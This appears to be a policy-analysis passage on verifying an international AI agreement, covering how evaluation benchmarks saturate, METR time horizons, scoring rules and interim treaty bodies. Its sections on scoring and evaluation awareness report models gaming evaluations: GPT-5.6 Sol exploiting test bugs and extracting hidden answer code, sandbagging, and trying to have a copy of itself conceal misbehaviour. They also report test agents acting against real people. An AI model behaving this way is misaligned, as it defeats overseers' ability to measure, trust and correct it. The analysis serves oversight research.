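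Registers and location checks can start before meters are ready. If computing power quadruples in the next year, chips added during that year would supply three-quarters of the total at the end of it. Waiting until then to start tracking would leave inspectors with four times as much untracked computing power to find.

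## How long AI evaluation protocols stay informative

A compute threshold can serve as a first filter, and chip tracking can show who has the hardware to train a powerful model. But inspectors would have to test a model to find out what it can do. The tasks in such tests go out of date quickly. Several leading sets have lasted less than two years, and one lasted about six months. Other parts of an evaluation protocol can stay in use much longer.

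### The layers of a protocol

A protocol has six layers, and each ages in its own way.

| Layer | Example | Main way it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A set of unpublished mathematics problems | Models solve nearly all of them, or learn the answers in training |
| Test software | The program that gives a model its tasks and tools | Models exploit its bugs, or it no longer works with older models |
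| Elicitation | Instructions, tools and time to reason | Settings that suited one model hold back the next |
| Scoring rule | Automatic checks or human graders | Models pass without doing the task properly |
| Trigger level | A score above which restrictions apply | The score no longer matches the danger |
| Access and records | A right to test models before release | Developers or governments withdraw their cooperation |

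Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance, for example by rewording the instructions or letting it reason for longer. Testers who neglect it can seriously misjudge what a model can do, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes.

Changing one part of an evaluation protocol can require changing another. If a treaty body replaced its tasks with harder ones, a trigger level of 50% would no longer represent the capability the states had agreed on. Someone would have to work out the equivalent level on the new tasks, and the states might have to negotiate it.

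### How quickly models use up the tasks

In July 2025 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of about 50 extremely hard mathematics problems. The best model that day scored 6.25% (Manifold prediction market, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*). OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and its GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected version (noze, *GPT-6 Astra*).

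ARC-AGI-3 stayed informative for even less time. It consists of simple games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. Less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with another version, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, which created the test, had expected models to need more moves than people even in games the models solved. With the other version, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

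| Test | Early result | Late result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.25% | 97.6%, on a corrected set | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test software | Under 6 months |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Published August 2024 | OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 | 18 months |
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 months |

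The useful life of a test can be shorter than these periods. A test distinguishes models poorly when they all score close to zero, just as it does when they all score close to 100%. ARC-AGI-3 may therefore have been informative for only part of its six months.

These four tests are not a fair sample, because they cover abilities that developers work hard to improve and advertise. Tests of less popular abilities might stay informative longer. But a treaty would probably cover some of the same abilities, since finding weaknesses in software is a programming task and automating AI research requires programming and mathematics.

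Correcting a benchmark can also change its scores. Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems in 2026 and removed twelve. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the ranking of the models stayed similar but all their scores rose, probably because the old answer key had marked correct answers as wrong. Part of the rise after GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% may therefore come from the correction. If a treaty had set its trigger at 50%, a model could have crossed it without becoming more capable.

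### Flawed coding tests

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of faults in the test. The benchmark contains 500 real problems from public software projects. For each one, a model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests rejected correct solutions for lacking details that the problem description left out, such as a particular function name.

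Eighty-two of the test's problems were flawed, about 16% of the full set. If those problems could be solved only by luck, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, so the test could show almost no further progress.

Models had also been trained on some of the answers. The problems come from public code that developers use for training, and every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A score above 84% might therefore have reflected memorization more than programming ability.

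OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken too. Since the best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, it must have passed broken ones amounting to at least roughly a tenth of the whole set. Some of the broken tasks have hidden tests that check too little and let an incomplete solution pass.

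OpenAI has an interest in which tests the industry uses to compare models, but its finding is more credible because it was correcting its own advice. The whole industry had used SWE-bench Verified for 18 months before OpenAI published these flaws. A treaty body that kept its tasks secret would prevent developers from training models on them, but fewer people would be able to find the mistakes.

### METR's time horizon and where it ran out

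METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with no fixed maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long skilled people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR first times people on the tasks. It then runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a curve to the results, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The curve can be written as

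$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half.

To find $h$, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the hard tasks were running out by early 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the true value could have been anywhere from 5 to 66. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite took a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

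METR published a new task suite in November 2026. In its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Relaying another outlet's report, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, with these tasks included, the time horizon of recent models such as Astra is about a working week and doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

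If horizons double every $D$ months, making the longest tasks $k$ times as long extends the life of the suite by

$$D \log_2 k$$

months. At $D = 3.6$, tasks ten times as long would buy only one more year. Over a wait as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention's 4.3 years, a horizon of one working week would grow to more than 400 years of full-time work. The trend may well break before then. But if it continued for even half that time, METR could no longer time a person on the longest tasks and would have to estimate their difficulty in some other way.

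### Three scores for one model

The scoring rule can matter as much as the tasks. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test software or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

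| How METR counted cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Too far beyond the suite to be reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If the trigger level were 40 hours, the same model would be legal under one rule and restricted under the other two.

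There is a case for each rule. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the test is meant to show whether a model can do the work honestly, but a treaty concerned with cyberattacks might want to count the ability to break into the test software. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other test scores shared by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Treaty inspectors might not have the developer's scores, or might have to treat them with suspicion.

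### Settings and test software

ARC Prize's two scores for Astra differ because of the software used to run the model. The standard software carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other software saves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. Scores also depend on how much the model reasons. At a low reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard software and 98.0% with the other.

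ARC Prize publishes results from both standard and adapted software because the standard software allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapted version is a better guide to what a model can do with the right support. A treaty against dangerous abilities should give more weight to the higher score, because anyone trying to misuse a model would pick the setup that works best. However, that setup can change with every model, and the developer usually knows more about it than anyone else.

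The limit on how much text an AI agent (a model that uses tools to complete tasks on its own) can process during a test might go out of date as models improve. In *International joint testing exercise*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that testers doubled this limit for two models, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, or pieces of words, per attempt. The models completed almost no additional tasks. The institute warns that more capable models might make better use of a higher limit, so one that was generous in 2025 could lead testers to underestimate a later model.

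New test software can also make results hard to compare with earlier ones. When METR adopted the British institute's software in January 2026, it recalculated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some older models were no longer publicly available, and others would have needed major changes to work with the new system (METR 2026). The new estimates mostly agreed with the old ones, but a treaty body would want to keep copies of old models so that it could make the same comparison.

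More capable models can also make the test software unsafe. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents in a cyber evaluation had used their internet access to act against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them.

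### Evaluation awareness

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognizes that it is being tested. It may then behave differently than in ordinary use, for example by following rules it would otherwise break or by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests does not have this problem, because an explosion produces the same waves whether or not anyone is recording them.

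METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was partly reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. METR would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection.

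New tasks prevent a model from recalling the answers, but it may still recognize that it is being tested if the setting is artificial or the tools work differently from real ones. The joint exercise led its participants to recommend realistic tasks and tools, partly for this reason. But as models improve, they may get better at detecting whatever is still artificial. Restricting internet access during a test protects outsiders but may also make the test easier to recognize.

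Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is aware of being tested, and the International Network advises them to report any they find. A model may also be aware of a test without writing anything about it, and researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure this. METR does not estimate how much awareness affected GPT-5.6 Sol's results.

Reading a model's written reasoning is useful only if training has not taught the model to hide its intentions there. METR praises OpenAI for not training its models against their written reasoning, because such training would give them an incentive to conceal things. METR says testers need deep access to the developer's internal systems to check whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring. A treaty would therefore need rules on access as well as better test tasks.

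### Can fresh tasks keep up?

These tests went out of date quickly, but that does not prove that testing must fall behind, because testers can keep replacing the tasks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security test, but noze reports that the model scored 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Models may know the old vulnerabilities from training, so removing them can make a test informative again, though for how long is unknown.

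Keeping tasks private also helps against memorized answers, but it cannot prevent saturation when models really improve. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld, so there is no sign that OpenAI's access helped. Models later solved nearly the whole set.

Rival states negotiating a treaty would also have to agree on who writes the secret tasks. A government that wrote them all could pass them to its own companies. Each side could instead write half the tasks and keep its half hidden, and inspectors could compare a model's scores on the two halves. This comparison would need far more than 48 problems, because Epoch AI did not consider even the difference between 25% and 55% statistically significant.

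Open-ended tasks may stay informative longer than tasks with a single right answer. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of their designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

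The drawback is that people have to grade the answers. In the joint exercise, grades from two AI models differed from human grades about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient in most languages. Human grading is slow and expensive, and inspectors from rival states might grade the same work differently.

### Setting a trigger level

A saturated test does not necessarily mean that AI has gained a dangerous ability. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour clear-cut tasks because they can be scored automatically, and so overstate what AI can do in real work. He cites OpenAI data from June to October 2026, when the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied. A few months of data from one company are not conclusive, but they are a reason not to treat a time horizon as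 a direct measure of danger.

A trigger can last longer if it is defined by an ability instead of a score, because the definition can still apply after every test task has been replaced. For example, OpenAI's safety rules include a "Critical" level for AI that can improve itself. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach that level, although METR had no reliable time horizon for the model.

A trigger based on a model's abilities leaves more room for dispute than one based on a test score. Two rival governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a model had reached the trigger, whereas a score of 51% is clearly above a trigger of 50%. The test ban treaty also leaves such judgements to its members, but requests for inspections are settled by a vote. An AI agreement with an ability-based trigger would need a comparable way to reach a decision.

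### Access and records

Rules on access and record-keeping can last longest because they do not depend on how capable the models are. A right to test a model before release, for example, applies equally to models from 2026 and 2030. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. A treaty could require the same access for every model without naming any test.

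Good records can also make old results useful again. The International Network advises testers to keep complete logs and to note the exact version of the model, the test and its settings. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in how it had graded one problem in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and it could regrade the saved answers without running the test again. Such records cannot show how an old model would have done on a new task, however, which can be tested only if someone has kept the model.

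Access rules may age slowly, but voluntary access can end at any time. In September 2026 UK AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Reports that month said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October a British minister said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). He conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology could not assume any outcome was permanent.

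Even with access, testers may not be free to publish what they find. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR writes that this review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An inspectorate would need a guaranteed right to report to the treaty's members, even if a company objected.

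### What government institutes have standardized

The International Network is the closest thing to a shared testing body for AI. Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom but not China. It ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, and published a third exercise in July 2025. The February exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

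The third exercise was the largest. One part used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The other part, on cybersecurity, used two existing tests. The participating institutes agreed on common settings for these tests, including ten attempts at each task, and then varied the settings to see how the results changed. The main aim was to improve the method, because the earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could greatly affect the results.

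UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight general principles that the Network had agreed on by February 2026. They include stating a test's purpose in advance, reporting uncertainty and making results repeatable. Five questions remained open, including how much testers should disclose and how to test a complete AI system instead of just the model. The Canadian institute has since argued that testers should disclose as much as possible but withhold details such as sensitive biological or cyber tasks.

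The Network's first detailed guidance followed on 24 July, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). It standardizes procedure, for instance by telling testers to adjust their prompts on one set of tasks and report results from another, and to use the same scoring criteria for every model. It also recommends a numbering system that distinguishes a major redesign of a test from a minor addition or a bug fix.

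The guidance covers only automatically scored tests. It does not cover tests of agents, attempts to bypass safeguards, how to write new tasks or how to interpret results, and it sets no common trigger level. Agents are the most serious omission, because the cyberattacks and automated research that governments worry about involve long tasks and the use of tools. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says members will turn to agents next.

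The guidance is also voluntary, and national practice is at an early stage. In early 2026 the US standards agency NIST wrote, in a request for comments on its own draft guidance, that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". In October the United Kingdom and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

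Chinese testers can read the Network's published guidance, but China had no vote on it. If the United States and China exchange testing practices, as Bessent expects, they could adopt the rules on records and version numbers fairly easily, since following them would reveal little about either side's models. Agreeing on shared secret tasks or access to unreleased models would be harder, and the Network has not standardized either even among friendly governments.

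## Would an interim AI body's designs be outdated before an agreement binds?

If the United States and China begin exchanging testing practices, they might one day set up an interim AI body. It would prepare compute thresholds, chip tracking and tests for an agreement that does not bind anyone yet. The test ban's history suggests an argument against relying on such a body:

1. The body must settle its technical designs early.
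2. The interim period will be long compared with the pace of AI progress.
3. The designs will not stay valid for that long.
4. The body cannot revise them cheaply enough, or soon enough, to keep up.

If all four premises are true of the same design, that design will be outdated at entry into force. A threshold that goes out of date every year does little harm if a committee can correct it in a week, and a chip that takes years to redesign is no problem if the old design stays valid for decades.

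### What the body has to settle early

The body would have to make early decisions about anything built into chips, because manufacturers need years to develop it. It would also have to start a chip register early, because a late one would miss many of the chips already sold.

Numerical thresholds can be set later. Scher and colleagues included them in their draft agreement to make it concrete, but they think a real agreement might leave the thresholds out. They compare this omission to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left each country to settle the details of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

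*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a two-stage agreement. Nobody can yet say exactly how well prepared for advanced AI the world should be before states lift their limits, so the first stage would last only until someone defined this. Negotiators could make a threshold temporary in the same way.

Governments want to know what they are giving up, so a legislature may refuse to ratify a ban on training runs above a threshold to be chosen later. As a reasonable compromise, the agreement could specify who sets the threshold, how they calculate it and how far they may move it, and include a provisional threshold for the first year. The body could also settle how inspectors access a model and keep records long before anyone writes the test tasks.

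### How long the wait might be

An agreement among many countries would probably take years. In November 2026, UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended without binding rules, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Nearly 100 countries wanted such rules quickly, but the talks require consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel objected. The countries gave themselves two more years to draft proposals, which may be optional.

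Some governments support going further on AI in general. Twenty-one countries and the European Commission want mandatory testing of the most advanced models and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). But the United States and China did not join them (The Hague Insider (2026), in *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*). In July, 29 countries signed a treaty to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*), but founding an organization is much easier than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

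A deal between the United States and China alone could enter into force faster. New START, another two-party treaty, did so ten months after it was signed. But the two governments have moved slowly even on modest steps. They discussed an emergency channel for AI incidents in September, and it was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

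A crisis might shorten the wait to weeks. Governments would then have to use whatever verification methods already existed, which is a reason to prepare some in advance.

Voluntary commitments can also move quickly. On 3 December, six companies that had signed a voluntary AI accord with the White House agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). But a rival government has little reason to trust auditors the companies hire.

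States could follow all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, which is called provisional application. The Open Skies signatories did this, but they left out the paragraph on updating sensors. An AI agreement would need its updating powers to apply from the start. Provisional application is also fragile, because a state can normally end it by announcing that it no longer intends to join the treaty.

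Even an early agreement might not need its full verification system for years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence but do not pause frontier development until 2035. Verification methods designed in 2029 for the pause would be six years old when it began.

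Whether a wait is long depends on the component. Even New START's ten-month wait would be long for test tasks, though short for a chip register.

### Useful lives compared with the wait

The table shows three possible waits, each divided by the useful life of each component. A result of 1 means the component's useful life ends just as the agreement enters into force. A result of 4 means the body would have gone through four versions of the component by then.

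| Component | Useful life | Measured or assumed? | 1-year wait | 4-year wait | 10-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMS pressure sensor | 15 years | Assumed | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| IMS data centre software | 16 years | Measured, one case | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Chip tracking | 6–10 years | Assumed | 0.1–0.2 | 0.4–0.7 | 1.0–1.7 |
| Compute threshold, if progress is threefold a year | 2.1 years | Rate measured, margin assumed | 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
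| Compute threshold, if progress is sixfold a year | 1.3 years | Rate measured, margin assumed | 0.8 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Test tasks | 1 year | Measured, four tests | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The sensor's 15 years come from the worked example by Doury and colleagues. The software's 16 years run from its delivery in 1998 to 2014, when it had become hard to maintain. A threshold counts as outdated when it is ten times too high, and a different margin would change its estimated lifespan. The figure for test tasks is a rounded average of four tests that lasted about six to 18 months.

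The figure for chip tracking is the least certain. Ansari estimates, based on his own judgement, that chip production will stay concentrated enough for governments to require new mechanisms until between 2032 and 2036. That is how long governments could impose tracking on manufacturers, but a register could stay accurate for longer. Other parts could fail sooner. Ansari notes that security hardware cannot switch to a new encryption method, so it would need replacing if experts stopped trusting the old one.

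The contrast between the test ban and AI holds even if the table's figures are inexact. A single test-ban sensor would outlast a ten-year wait, but the AI body would need five sets of test tasks in that time, even if each set lasted twice as long as the table assumes.

An inspection schedule can also become too slow even if every instrument works perfectly. In Gan's model, two countries pause AI development but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, but less than six if it resumed two years later. Inspectors who took eight months to discover a violation would therefore be in time at first but too late after two years.

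The faster inspectors have to be, the more monitoring costs. After 18.9 months in Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worthwhile even at the start. Gan calls the inputs illustrative, so the exact months mean little. A pause would still plausibly need faster inspections over time, because the chips that could be used to break it would keep accumulating.

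### Can the body revise its designs in time?

The test ban's Preparatory Commission has shown that a body can revise its designs without a treaty in force, for example by installing better xenon detectors. But it has been slow, and the software rewrite planned in 2014 is still unfinished. In those 12 years, an AI body would have needed about 12 sets of test tasks.

METR works much faster, and changed both its test software and its task suite in 2026. Unlike METR, though, an interim body would probably need rival governments to approve its tasks.

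Research on the hardware has also received little funding. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for work on one family of secure chip designs, and a further $2–10 million expected for hardware mechanisms in 2025. Even $10 million is less than the CTBTO's budget for one month. As of early 2025, hardly anyone was working on the hardest problems, in which a government, its chip makers and its cloud companies all cooperate to deceive inspectors. Revision is therefore slow partly because the research has been neglected, and more funding could speed it up.

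The four-premise argument holds for test tasks if states freeze them at signature, and for a compute threshold if states write the number into the treaty. Both would probably be outdated after four years. But states don't have to do either, so the argument doesn't hold for test tasks or compute thresholds in general. It is weakest for a chip register, which should stay usable through all but the longest waits. Usage meters would be hard to change once they were in chips, but nobody knows how long they would stay valid, because nobody has built a working one.

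### Ways to keep a design current

| Remedy | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep numbers in manuals | Governments give up some control over figures they care about | The committee deadlocks, or has no power before entry into force |
| Tie the threshold to an index of progress | Someone has to keep measuring progress, with data from developers | The index is wrong, or developers manipulate it |
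| Require a level of performance and leave the equipment open | Inspectors have to test and approve each new device | The required level becomes too low |
| Renew the rules on fixed dates | Governments have to keep negotiating | A rule expires before they agree on a new one |
| Budget for replacements from the start | States pay for work that they may never use | Large contributors stop paying |

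Keeping a threshold in a manual is useful only if the committee meets often. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil under which states would review the threshold at least once a year. If algorithmic progress is threefold to sixfold a year, the threshold would be three to six times too high by the next annual meeting. More frequent reviews, as Casper and colleagues suggest, would keep the error much smaller. Under either schedule, the committee would need authority to act before the treaty enters into force.

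With an index, the threshold could fall without a meeting. Suppose the index lowers it threefold every year, but progress is actually sixfold. After four years the threshold would be

$$\left(\frac{6}{3}\right)^4 = 16$$

times too high. That is a serious error, but a fixed threshold would be 6⁴, or about 1,300, times too high. If progress were only twofold, the index would make the threshold about five times too strict and restrict harmless research.

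Developers would also have a reason to distort the index, for example by hiding how little compute their best models needed. Casper and colleagues quote a warning from Jón Danielsson that "any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes". An index therefore seems most useful as a fallback that applies when the committee does not agree on a better number. A state could then no longer keep a lax threshold by blocking every decision.

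Performance requirements suit chip tracking. For example, a rule could require a method to show which country a chip is in, without naming Nvidia's software. A Chinese manufacturer could then use its own method, but the other side would have to test it, which can take time, as it did with the Russian camera system under Open Skies. The required performance can also become outdated. If Gan is right about response times, a rule that inspectors must find a violation within eight months would need tightening during the pause.

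Fixed renewal dates force governments to review a rule, but the rule may lapse, as the Open Skies decision on infrared scanners did. Keeping the old rule in force until members agree on a new one would prevent a gap. However, a state that benefits from the old rule could then refuse to agree.

A replacement budget would have to reflect how quickly each part ages. Over ten years the body might need ten sets of test tasks and perhaps one major update of its tracking system. There appears to be no public estimate of the cost of a set of tasks secure enough for a treaty. The test ban's secretariat has also found that an approved budget is not enough if the United States pays late.

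A more drastic option is to restrict research, as the draft agreement would, so that the designs go out of date more slowly. But inspectors would then have to check what researchers were doing as well as where the chips were, a problem that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines. The methods for checking research could also go out of date.

### Waiting or preparing early

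There is a good case for delaying some of the work. Tasks written in 2027 for an agreement in 2031 would almost certainly be useless by then, so the money would be better spent later. Governments could also commit too early to technology that does not work. Ansari warns against passing rules that depend on mechanisms nobody has developed, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility. He would have governments pay for the research first.

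Barnett argues that waiting is also risky, because developments in the meantime could make an agreement impossible to verify. His most worrying example is a catastrophically dangerous model trained before any limits apply. Even if the developer deleted it, other states could not be sure that no copy remained. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, and the largest openly available models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Because a copy might survive, inspectors would have to watch even small clusters.

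Political obstacles may be easier to overcome. Barnett rates governments' refusal to accept international verification as reversible, but the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If he is right, governments could agree to inspections in 2032 and find that inspections no longer work. He also thinks nobody would recognize the point of no return in advance, because there is no reliable way to tell how many untracked chips are too many or to predict a model's abilities before training.

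This is a good argument for starting a chip register and researching monitoring hardware now, because lost time on either is hard to recover. But it is not a reason to write the final test tasks or fix a threshold years ahead.

Barnett says his recommendations would impose relatively small burdens today, but some could impose large ones on particular groups. He suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and having them rent computing power from cloud companies instead. Universities and small firms would then depend more on a few large companies. He also suggests that new chips should work only if they can prove their location. Ansari expects importing countries to resist giving chip-producing states that much control.

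The timing matters most for usage meters, which might take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. If work began in January 2027, meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and January 2035. If governments waited until January 2030, meters would be widespread between mid-2035 and January 2038. Only the fastest schedule would then meet the later of Ansari's two dates for when governments lose the leverage to require the meters, which is 2036.

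Governments don't have to pay for everything at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests starting with pilot programmes, then having expert attackers try to defeat the technology, and only then manufacturing it. The early steps do not require a treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a dedicated verification project at a US Energy Department national laboratory, with Nvidia working under a defence contract. China might not trust hardware from a US government laboratory, so it would need a chance to examine and attack the designs itself.

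Preparation could also shorten the wait. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that effective verification could catalyze agreements, as it has before. But it may not be enough, since the test ban treaty has not entered into force even though its verification network is nearly complete. Good verification removes one reason for a government to refuse an agreement, but the government may have others.

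If nothing is ready when governments decide to act, they may have to use much blunter measures. In June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Without working monitors, governments in an AI agreement could face a similar choice on a much larger scale, with switching off the chips as the last resort.

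### What an outdated system is still good for

An outdated verification system can still provide trained staff and tested procedures. Open Skies crews used their trial flights to learn how to plan a flight with the other side, and most of what they learned about this did not depend on film. The test ban's inspectors have practised negotiating access to a site, which they would have to do whatever detectors they carried.

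AI testers need this kind of practice as well. UK AISI learned that its rules on internet access were too loose only after agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. A body that did not operate until the agreement entered into force might make the same mistake in its first real inspection, with a rival government watching. Staff would also need regular retraining, because experience with the models of 2027 might not be enough to test those of 2031.

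Old technical designs can keep some value too. A threshold that is ten times too high still covers anyone who trains a very large model, including developers who don't know the most efficient methods. A saturated test can still identify weak models that need no further examination, provided they are not failing on purpose. A register started in 2027 would greatly narrow the search for missing chips in 2031, even if it had gaps.

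All this depends on inspectors knowing that the system is outdated. If a treaty still treated an old test as proof that a model was safe, states might relax their own monitoring, and a developer could cite a passing result to defend a dangerous model. The outdated test could then be worse than no test. The body should therefore publish what each method can no longer detect, even though member governments may dislike paying for a system whose operators keep pointing out its weaknesses.
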